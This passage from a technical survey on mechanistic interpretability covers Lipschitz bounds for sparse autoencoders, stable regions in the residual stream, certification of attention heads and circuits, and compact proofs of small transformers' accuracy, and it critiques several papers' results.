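For any value $t=\|D\Delta h\|$, the quantity $t\|\Delta x\|-t^2$ is at most $\|\Delta x\|^2/4$. Therefore $2\lambda_2\|\Delta h\|^2\le\|\Delta x\|^2/4$, and the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}.$$

For $\lambda_2=10^{-4}$, the value that Chaudhry and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B, the bound is about 35. In the example with two nearly parallel directions, if we leave out the sparsity term, the codes become about $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$. They are now 0.28 apart, within the 0.35 that the bound allows. However, both latents are now active for each activation, where one had been enough.

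The theorem covers the optimal code for a fixed dictionary and fixed weights $w_i$. The trained encoder only approximates that code with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so the bound of 35 doesn't apply to the latents a researcher would read. The encoder has its own Lipschitz constant, which is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix and may be larger or smaller than 35.

On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128 active latents, the elastic-net SAE left 39% of its latents permanently inactive, compared with 80% for a TopK SAE. But it explained only 47% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE explained 66%. With about 32 active latents, the elastic-net SAE explained 20% and the TopK SAE 51%. These experiments test whether the elastic-net SAE uses its dictionary well. An attack like those of Li and colleagues, or a paraphrase test, would show whether its latents are also more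 stable.

### When a trained SAE has a Lipschitz constant

Some theory simply assumes that a trained SAE is Lipschitz. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), Gupte, Zhang and Khalili use this assumption to study pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. If pruning changes an activation by $\delta$ and the SAE's reconstruction function $f$ has constant $L$, then

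$$\|x'-f(x')\|\le\|x-f(x)\|+(1+L)\|\delta\|, \qquad x'=x+\delta.$$

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is $L$-Lipschitz, its reconstruction error can grow by at most $(1+L)$ times the change in the activation. The justification given for this assumption covers activation functions such as ReLU and GELU, but common SAEs use others.

| Encoder | What happens as a latent's score falls | Finite Lipschitz constant |
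|---|---|---|
| ReLU | It shrinks smoothly to zero | Yes |
| TopK | It drops to zero when it leaves the top $k$ | No |
| JumpReLU | It drops to zero at a learned threshold | No |

The Gemma SAEs in the experiments use JumpReLU, so the inequality isn't guaranteed to hold for them. A valid version would need an extra term for every latent that crosses its threshold.

Their experimental results don't depend on the assumption. They removed half of the weights of Gemma-2-2B by three methods and left the SAEs unchanged. Removing the smallest weights lowered the variance that the SAEs explained from 88% to 79%, while Wanda, a method based on typical activations as well as weight size, lowered it only to 86%. Interventions degraded more. On a test of whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept, the score fell from 0.045 to 0.013 with the first method and to 0.033 with Wanda.

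A bound on the reconstruction also does little to constrain the latents. In the example with two nearly parallel directions, changing the latents from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ moves the reconstruction by only 0.01, but it changes the explanation if the two latents have different labels.

### Regions where the output barely changes

A model's output often barely changes when its activations change slightly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the residual-stream vectors $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer and fed the model the mixtures $A+\alpha(B-A)$. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the output stayed nearly constant except for a sharp change around the middle. For prompts with similar meanings,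 such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump in the output became sharper with more training and in larger models, and networks with random weights showed almost no jump. Training therefore creates these stable regions, also called activation plateaus. They are much larger than the regions on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign.

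Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured the derivative directly. They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps its length constant, and recorded how fast the output of a block of layers moved. This speed is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the block's Jacobian by the direction of travel. It was low around activations from real text and peaked about 90 degrees away. On a circle through two real activations, a region of high speed formed a barrier between them. There was no barrier between pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The height of the barrier distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUC of at least 0.938 in every model.

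They then used the regions to steer Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the steering vector's strength for each token so that the activation landed where the speed was lowest in the next region. On web text, this reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens to 6.6%, from 8.2% with the best fixed strength. The best possible strength for each token would have reduced it to 3.9%. The gain is modest, but it shows that the regions predict behaviour.

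### What a Jacobian shows inside a stable region

An activation inside a stable region can be important even if the Jacobian there is small. The function $\tanh(10x)$ has a slope of only 0.002 at $x=0.5$, so a linear estimate predicts that moving to $x=-0.5$ changes the output by 0.002. The output actually changes by about 2, because the function is steep around zero. Attribution patching also uses a linear estimate, so it can miss important components when a patch carries an activation across a boundary. Janiak and colleagues found a steady response between similar prompts, which suggests that a linear estimate may work much better for small changes in meaning.

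The Jacobian's directions may still be useful where its size is misleading. The J-lens averages derivatives taken at real activations, where Finlayson and colleagues found low speeds. Yet swapping concepts along the J-lens vectors often redirected the model's answers. Those swaps are large changes, so the derivatives must have contained some information about how the model behaves farther from those activations.

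One property of features doesn't appear in a single Jacobian at all. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and measured the angle at which the output began to change substantially. They compared each concept direction with mixtures of two, and modelled the response to a change $v$ as a function of

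$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i^\top v|^p,$$

where the $f_i$ are feature directions and the weights $w_i$ measure the model's sensitivity to each. If $p=2$, the model is as sensitive to mixtures as to pure directions, once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity. If $p>2$, mixtures have to go further to have the same effect. The average $p$ was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents, but between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions and other controls. Concept directions gave values above 2 in all six models tested.

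The effect is consistent but small. An equal mixture has to move $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as far as a pure direction, or about 6% further for $p=2.42$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the model corrects interference between overlapping features while still responding to real ones. They accept that the stable regions could have another cause. In preliminary work, some directions with a high $p$ did not behave like features.

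To first order, a change $v$ moves the output by $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The squared length of this movement, $v^\top J^\top J v$, is always quadratic in $v$ (the $p=2$ case). A Jacobian with respect to a 4,000-dimensional activation has at most 4,000 perpendicular singular directions, so it can't distinguish a larger number of overlapping features from all their mixtures. Detecting whether the model responds differently to features than to mixtures requires steps large enough to leave the stable region, and outside that region the Jacobian no longer describes the model.

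## Can certification methods put guarantees on interpretability findings?

Proving that an interpretability finding is stable requires a bound that covers every change in a chosen set, because an attack can only show that a finding is unstable. Researchers have recently sought such guarantees for attention patterns and for circuits. The guarantees cover changes to the embeddings, to the examples used to find a circuit, or to the activations outside the circuit.

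### Three questions about an attention head

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a head that someone has interpreted by looking at single prompts, for example as attending to the earlier copy of a repeated name. They let every coordinate of every token's embedding change by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time, and ask three questions about the head's attention weights at one position:

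- Does the same token always get the most weight?
- Do certain chosen tokens always get at least a given share of the weight between them?
- How concentrated is the attention? They measure this by the entropy $-\sum_j s_j\log s_j$ of the weights $s_j$, which is 0 when one token gets all the weight and largest when all tokens share it equally.

Softmax preserves the order of the attention scores, so answering the first question only requires a proof that no other score can exceed the highest one. A score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the same perturbation, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. Suppose the query is $1+0.1\alpha$ and the key is $1-0.1\alpha$, for $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1. Their product is $1-0.01\alpha^2$, which stays between 0.99 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.81 to 1.21.

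Zhang and colleagues preserve the dependence with constrained polynomial zonotopes. Each point in an ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, with each vector multiplied by its own factor between $-1$ and $1$. The polynomial version also allows products of factors, so it can represent a query times a key exactly. The constrained version adds equations that the factors must satisfy.

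In the first layer of a model that doesn't normalise before attention, a rival's score minus the leader's score is exactly a quadratic polynomial in the factors. Suppose it is

$$-0.5 + 0.2\alpha_1 - 0.3\alpha_1^2 + 0.1\alpha_1\alpha_2.$$

Adding the largest possible value of each term gives $-0.5+0.2+0+0.1=-0.2$, which is negative, so the rival never catches up. The squared term contributes 0 because $\alpha_1^2$ can't be negative. A method that let $\alpha_1^2$ range from $-1$ to 1 would add 0.3, raising the bound to 0.1, and the proof would fail. GPT-2 does normalise before attention, which adds an error term and makes the bound looser.

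### Attention weights that must sum to 1

The other two questions need limits on the weights themselves. Because the weights always sum to 1, they can't all take their extreme values together. In the paper's example, three tokens have these limits:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the weights could vary independently, token 1 could fall to 0.5 while token 2 rose to 0.5, so token 1's lead would not be certain. Because the weights must sum to 1, token 2 always stays 0.2 behind. The example is extreme because the lowest possible weights already sum to 1, which leaves only one possible set of weights. The theorem it is meant to illustrate also guarantees an improvement of at least 0.3 for these upper limits, but the actual improvement is 0.2.

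The idea still works when the weights can vary more. Suppose the limits are 0.45 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.45 and 0.2 to 0.4. If each weight is treated independently, tokens 1 and 2 could again tie. But the lower limits sum to 0.85, which leaves only 0.15 of the total of 1 to distribute. Even if token 2 gets all of it, its weight reaches only 0.35, which is 0.1 below token 1's minimum.

The same reasoning applies to the second question. If all the other tokens together can have at most 0.4 of the weight, the chosen tokens together must have at least 0.6, even if their individual lower limits add up to less.

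### Carrying the set through the layers

To certify a head in a later layer, Zhang and colleagues need to know which activations can reach it. Applying the zonotope rules layer by layer adds error at each step, and on a four-layer toy transformer at a radius of 0.01, it certified nothing in the third and fourth layers. Zhang and colleagues instead treat all the layers before the head as one function $f$ and linearise it once, using its Jacobian at the original input $x_0$.

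Each column of the Jacobian, multiplied by $\epsilon$, becomes one of the vectors in a new zonotope. All tokens share the same factors, so changes that affect two tokens' scores equally can cancel when the method compares those scores. For eight tokens in GPT-2, the Jacobian has 6,144 columns. The method keeps the 128 largest and combines the others, along with the linearisation error, into one extra term per token.

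For output coordinate $i$, the linearisation error is at most

$$\epsilon\,\sup_z \|\nabla f_i(z)-\nabla f_i(x_0)\|_1,$$

where $z$ ranges over all the allowed inputs and the norm adds up absolute values. As with attribution patching, the error depends on how fast the gradient changes. Zhang and colleagues can't compute a tight bound on this quantity for a transformer. They take the largest value found at 30 sampled points, add an estimated correction for variation between them, and apply a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

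The main limit of the work is that its results for deeper layers and whole models are well-tested estimates rather than proofs, because they rely on a sample that may have missed the point where the gradient changes most. Certificates of which token gets the most weight in the first layer need no Jacobian step and are backed by a mathematical proof.

This risk is real. An earlier draft used a safety factor of 1.5 for GPT-2's predictions, and attacks changed the prediction on two inputs that the method had certified. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures. No attack has since changed a certified prediction in 450 combinations of input and radius, but these include the cases that the new factor was chosen to fix.

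Zhang and colleagues reply that the Lipschitz constant of the layers also gives a provable bound on the error, and that their padded estimate never exceeded 1.33% of this bound on the toy transformer. This shows that the provable bound is very loose, but not that the estimate is large enough. The provable bound doesn't guarantee a certificate calculated from the smaller estimate. Ordinary attention also has no global Lipschitz constant, so for GPT-2 the provable bound would have to be local.

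### Two GPT-2 heads with the same label

Kevin Wang and colleagues had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10 (layer 0, heads 1 and 10), as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier copy. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts that each repeat a name and tried to certify which token gets the most attention weight.

| Head | Prompts showing the pattern without perturbation | Certified at 0.0005 | Certified at 0.001 | Certified at 0.002 |
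|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The difference between the two heads is large, and it doesn't depend on the sampled error because both are in the first layer. Zhang and colleagues overstate it when they call the difference invisible to single-input inspection, since head 0.1 shows the expected pattern on only 36 of the unperturbed prompts. The low rate for head 0.1 also doesn't prove that its attention changes, because a certificate can fail when the bound is loose.

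The questions can have different answers for the same head. On 30 prompts that end with a repeated token, head 0.5's most-attended token was certifiable on 47% of prompts at radius 0.001, while its concentration was certifiable on all of them. At radius 0.002, head 0.10's top token was certifiable on 73% of prompts and its concentration on none. Anyone who claims that a head is stable therefore has to specify which property is stable.

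### Deeper layers and whole models

The next table gives the share of cases in which the method certified the most-attended token and the share in which random sampling and attacks found no change. If the certificates are valid, the first share can't exceed the second.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | No change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
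| GPT-2, third layer (one prompt) | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |

In GPT-2's second layer, interval arithmetic certified 26.9%, while CROWN, the linear relaxation method, certified only 0.2%. The new method clearly improves on both, but the gap between what it certifies and what attacks leave unchanged grows quickly with model size.

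The results for the other two questions in GPT-2's first layer have a more serious problem. At radius 0.001, the method certified that the chosen tokens kept enough weight in 95.4% of cases, but only 89.0% of cases withstood attacks. At radius 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. The certified entropy ranges were also slightly narrower than the ranges that attacks produced. Neither result is possible if the certificates are valid. Zhang and colleagues present the first discrepancy as an advantage of their method, but either the two percentages measure different things or some of the certificates are false. One possible cause is that the method finds extreme score differences with a local optimiser, which can stop short of the true extreme. GPT-2's results on which token gets the most weight don't show this contradiction, but one result on the four-layer toy transformer does. In its last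 layer, where the certificates rely on the sampled error, the method certified the most-attended token in 85% of cases at radius 0.005, but attacks left it unchanged in only 80%.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to predictions. For BERT-tiny, a small sentiment classifier, they certified 95 of 100 predictions at radius 0.002. For GPT-2 at the same radius, they certified that the predicted next token stayed ahead of the other 19 most likely tokens on 90% of 50 inputs. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the rate fell to 40% because they used a cruder bound for the remaining tokens. They estimated from 20 samples how far the final hidden vector can move, then doubled the estimate.

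All these radii are too small to cover a change of wording. In BERT-tiny, the two closest token embeddings differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, fifteen times the largest radius used for that model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a set containing five paraphrases of a sentence and all the mixtures of them. BERT-tiny's two first-layer heads had looked identical on the small ball, but they differed on all three questions on this set. The certificates for this set cover five real sentences, but most of the mixtures they also cover don't correspond to any text.

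### Which head to remove

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the certificates help decide which attention heads to prune, using a transformer with 1,218 parameters and two heads per layer, trained to find a marked token. Removing either of the heads they studied left accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. The gradient of the loss was about 50,000 times larger for head 1 than for head 0, so a rule based on gradients would remove head 0.

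The certificates suggested the opposite. At radius 0.02, the most-attended token was certifiable in 97% of cases for head 1 and 72% for head 0. Because the task requires attention to follow the marked token, Zhang and colleagues concluded that head 0 was performing the task and that head 1 was stable because it was inert, and they removed head 1.

Over 20 training runs, the model's accuracy under attack at radius 0.05 averaged 84.5% when the certificates were used to choose the head, compared with 78.5% when the gradients were used. The choices differed in eight runs, and the certificate-based choice was better in all eight. This is a fair demonstration that a gradient can mislead, but it doesn't show that a proof was needed, because a simple attack ranked the heads in the same order as the certificates. The attack changed 18.3% of head 0's attention targets and 5.0% of head 1's. The model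 is also tiny, and the decision relied on knowing what the task required.

### Certifying a circuit against changes in its examples

Circuits depend on the examples that researchers use to find them. If replacing a few photographs of crocodiles changes the "crocodile" circuit, the circuit may reflect those photographs more than the concept. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to this problem. The method randomly deletes whole examples instead of adding noise to the images, so its guarantee covers edits to the dataset but not perturbed inputs.

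Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. Delete each example with probability $p$ and run the algorithm on what is left. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include a component, such as a neuron, if the runs show with high confidence that the algorithm selects it more than a fraction $\tau$ of the time.
3. Exclude a component if the algorithm rejects it that consistently, and abstain on the rest. The final circuit leaves out the components on which the method abstains.

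The certified number of edits follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. A run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and then it gives the same result as before. The rate at which the algorithm selects a component can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5-\tau$, so

$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

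For images, Anani and colleagues use $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which gives $r=1$, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image out of 50.

This argument proves less than the paper's theorem, under which a certified component keeps its status after the edits. A component that the algorithm selected in every run could be selected in only 60% of runs after one replacement. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so repeating the whole procedure would leave the component out. The proof rules out a component switching from mostly selected to mostly rejected, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit stays the same.

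### Accuracy and size of certified circuits

Anani and colleagues tested each circuit by switching off everything outside it. The table gives the best accuracy across all circuit sizes, and the share of neurons or connections kept in the circuit that achieved it. The image results are for ResNet-101, a 101-layer classifier, and the others are for GPT-2.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
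|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV, objects in unusual settings | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Indirect object | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Harder indirect object, prompts with distractions | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| Next year in a sequence | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate on every task. They also beat circuits built by a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improves on averaging alone. In the circuit for digital watches, the method kept neurons that responded to watch faces and dropped many that responded to hands and wrists. With stored scores, the whole procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as finding one ordinary circuit.

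A part of the network can get 94% of the ImageNet-A photographs right, although the complete network gets only 7%, because Anani and colleagues test each class's circuit only on images of that class. A network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on the crocodile images. Removing the neurons that support other classes pushes the network towards this behaviour, so a high score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the answer, but not that it can tell crocodiles from other animals. The ordinary ImageNet test also reuses the images that the method used to find the circuits. On a vision transformer, the gain in best accuracy was at most about two percentage points.

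The language results have much larger certified radii, up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts, but reaching such radii requires deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. A component can pass a threshold of 85% or more only if the algorithm also selects it when there is no data, so these radii depend on how the algorithm handles an empty set. The certificate for 9 edits on the indirect-object task is easier to interpret because its runs have about five prompts each. For images, certified circuits still outperformed ordinary ones at a radius of 59 when each class had 1,000 images.

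### Finding circuits with a verifier

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives guarantees about perturbed inputs. The method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeds both the same input, and treats the pair as one larger network. A standard verifier based on CROWN tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a tolerance for every input in a ball. The search for a circuit starts from the full network and removes a component only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within the tolerance.

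This search was compared with one that checks agreement only on sampled inputs. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains runway images for guiding aircraft.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the ball | Average components, sampled | Average components, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
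| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search ensures by design that all the verified circuits agree throughout the ball, so the more informative results are how often the sampled circuits fail and how few extra components fix the problem. However, the sampled search took less than a second, and the verifier can handle only small vision networks.

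A circuit's behaviour also depends on the values researchers give to the components outside it, usually zero or an average. Hadad and colleagues can instead require agreement for all the values those components could have when the input is in a given region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this stricter condition.

Verification can also show whether a circuit is as small as it looks. In one of their toy examples, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the network combines six components by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

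$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad 0.$$

The output is always $x_2$. The first three components form a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them makes it unfaithful. But removing both copies of $x_1$ together leaves a faithful circuit with one component. Testing one removal at a time can therefore miss a much smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem when adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions on the two kinds of guarantee that ensure this property holds.

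### Changing the model to make it verifiable

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a verifier to check a circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani ran the check only after training a version of GPT-2 with simpler attention and activation functions and then removing its normalisation layers.

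Ordinary circuit discovery on this model found a quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections that gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. A circuit for the similar task of closing brackets got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

Somani then replaced two heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to determine where to attend, and retrained only the weights that carry those heads' outputs. The final circuit has three connections and passes through one MLP and one of the programmed heads. Using exact arithmetic, Somani confirmed that the circuit chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that removing any connection changed some answers. The choice also stayed the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final residual-stream vector. Only a linear readout follows that vector, so the margin certificate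 is exact there, but it doesn't cover changes to the prompt or to earlier activations.

Each connection is necessary within the circuit, but the full model mostly works without it. When Somani switched off the two original heads, the model was still correct on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts because it had another way to compute the answer. The certificate for the small circuit is valid, but it is not a complete account of how the model closes quotation marks.

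### A stable reading can be wrong

A reading is stable if it agrees with other readings of the same kind, but it is correct only if it matches what the model does. A lens that returned the word "French" for every activation would be stable at any radius but would explain nothing. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) treats stability as a prerequisite for reliability. In its tests on tabular data, the stability of an interpretation was not associated with the accuracy of the model's predictions. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also analyses stability and correctness separately for descriptions of neurons.

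*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This is plausible when errors vary between examples, as with the wrist neurons that certification removed from the watch circuit, but it fails when every example shares the same error. If every photograph of a watch included a wrist, every random subset would too, and the method could certify the wrist neurons as part of the circuit.

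For some components, stability is undesirable. A head that attends to a repeated name should shift its attention when that name changes. The inert head in the pruning study had the better certificates because it didn't respond to the input in the way the task required. A useful guarantee would show that a head's attention stays fixed under irrelevant changes and moves under relevant ones. The certificates of Zhang and colleagues cover only the first requirement, so researchers still need interventions to find out whether a head matters.

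Proving that a circuit always gives the model's output does not rule out other explanations. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, the component $x_2$ is a faithful circuit on its own, but so is the pair $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$, and neither circuit contains the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the similar point that descriptions of a single circuit can differ in their level of detail and all be faithful.

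*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness (giving the same outputs as the model) from explanatory faithfulness (matching its internal steps). The verifiers establish behavioural faithfulness. Somani's program chooses the right quotation mark on every prompt in the list, but Somani doesn't claim that the attention head it replaced implemented the same rule.

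## Can knowing a network's mechanism give a tighter certificate?

A certificate is loose when its proof allows for combinations of events that never happen in the network. Someone who understands the network may be able to rule out some of these combinations. In small networks, researchers have used this kind of understanding to make proofs millions of times shorter. In language models, the same kind of calculation shows how quickly small errors in an explanation could grow.

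### Composition scores and the layer product

The layer product is often loose because successive layers' strongest directions don't line up. For two linear layers $W_1$ and $W_2$, the fraction of this bound that the pair actually reaches is

$$\frac{\|W_2W_1\|}{\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|}.$$

If the fraction is 1, the layer product is exact, and if it is close to 0, the layer product is very loose.

Interpretability researchers compute almost the same ratio for another purpose. In their framework paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wanted to find out which attention heads use the output of an earlier head. Each head has a matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what it writes to the residual stream, and a matrix $W_{QK}$, which determines the attention scores. The composition score for a later head's keys is

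$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}.$$

Transposing $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ gives the score for queries, and replacing it with $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ gives the score for values. The key score helps researchers find induction heads, which match the current token to an earlier copy and predict the token that followed that copy. An induction head gets its keys from an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

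The two ratios can disagree because they use different norms. They are close for the misaligned diagonal layers from the section on certificates, where the spectral ratio is 0.01 and the Frobenius ratio is 0.014. But for two orthogonal 64-by-64 matrices, the layer product is exact and the spectral ratio is 1, while the Frobenius ratio is only $8/(8\times 8) = 0.125$. Random matrices of that size also have a Frobenius ratio of about 0.125. Elhage and colleagues subtract this random baseline, which would give the orthogonal pair a composition score of about zero. A low composition score therefore doesn't prove that the layer product is loose. *formalizing composition*, a forum post on defining such a score, treats the Frobenius norm as only one candidate.

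### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of trained models to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. Their proofs rely on what a particular model learned, unlike the attention certificates of Zhang and colleagues, which use facts about all attention heads, such as weights that sum to 1.

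Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and on average the models were right 99.92% of the time. Each model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The model attends from the last number in the sequence, but the value of that number hardly affects this pattern. The matrix of attention scores is therefore close to rank one, meaning all its rows are nearly multiples of a single row. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and its second largest is about 13.

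The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention outputs a weighted average. If the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on the sequences that mix their numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

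To make the proof shorter than cubic, Gross and colleagues used the mechanism. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof can treat them all as the most harmful one. They also replaced some matrices with low-rank approximations and bounded the remainder. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound. They measured the understanding behind it by the number of unexplained dimensions, the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour. The table rounds both measures to powers of two. The direct path is the route from the last number to the output that bypasses attention.

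| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank attention scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |
| Quadratic attention scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

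The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The later proofs lose far more and save little further work. Their work grows more slowly with the size of the model, but this hardly matters with a vocabulary of 64.

Understanding the model also tightened bounds without lengthening the proof. Bounding two terms separately, as in interval arithmetic, is too pessimistic when they share a variable. Gross and colleagues knew which variables barely affected each part of the model, so they moved the average of one term into the other before finding the minimum. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

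A more accurate explanation of a network's mechanism should give a tighter bound. For proofs that treat the attention scores as rank one, the bounds were tighter for models whose scores were closer to rank one. The relation was moderate even for the type of proof where it was strongest ($R^2 = 0.41$).

In these experiments, knowing the mechanism never gave a tighter bound than checking every input. It made a reasonable bound possible with much less computation, which matters for larger models because nobody can run them on every input. Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models. They also couldn't find a much shorter proof for the part of the model that copies the chosen number.

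### Why small unexplained errors add up

The matrix of attention scores is a product of four matrices, two that embed the numbers and two that form queries and keys. Gross and colleagues removed the leading singular directions from each of the four and tried to bound the product of the remainders. Attention depends on differences between scores in the same row, so they needed to bound the largest such difference. Two entries in the same row of a matrix differ by at most $\sqrt2$ times its norm, for the same reason that $\sqrt2$ appears in the margin certificate.

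They also used a method based on row differences. For a product $AB$, the entries in row $r$ differ by at most

$$\sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

If row $r$ of $A$ is $(0.1, -0.2)$ and the entries in the two rows of $B$ span ranges of 3 and 1, the limit is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. The next table gives the results for one of the models.

| Method | Limit on the largest difference |
|---|---|
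| Multiply the four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Row differences, multiplying some of the matrices first | 5.7 |
| Spectral norm of the product | 10.7 |
| Frobenius norm of the product | 17 |
| Product of the four spectral norms | 43 |
| Row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. The true error is too small to matter much, but with an error limit of 43, a proof can't guarantee that the model attends more to 45 than to 40. With a limit of 2,732, it can't guarantee anything about attention.

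For these matrices, the spectral norm of the product is 7.6 and the product of their spectral norms is about 30, a ratio of about 0.25. The corresponding Frobenius figures are 12 and 1,932, a ratio of 0.006. Random matrices with the same inner dimension of 32 would give a Frobenius ratio of about $(1/\sqrt{32})^3 \approx 0.0055$, so the remainders combine almost exactly as random matrices would. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random values, the largest difference was about 1.3, not far from the true 1.85.

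Treating the remainders as random would therefore give roughly the right error, but it would not be a proof. A proof has to allow for the remainders lining up in the worst possible way unless someone shows that they don't, and the only way Gross and colleagues found to show this was to multiply the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest, as one alternative, accepting heuristic estimates for typical cases instead of worst-case proofs.

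### Proofs for addition and permutations

The models that find the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that has an MLP and was trained to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the result.

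Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For a few frequencies $k$, it computes

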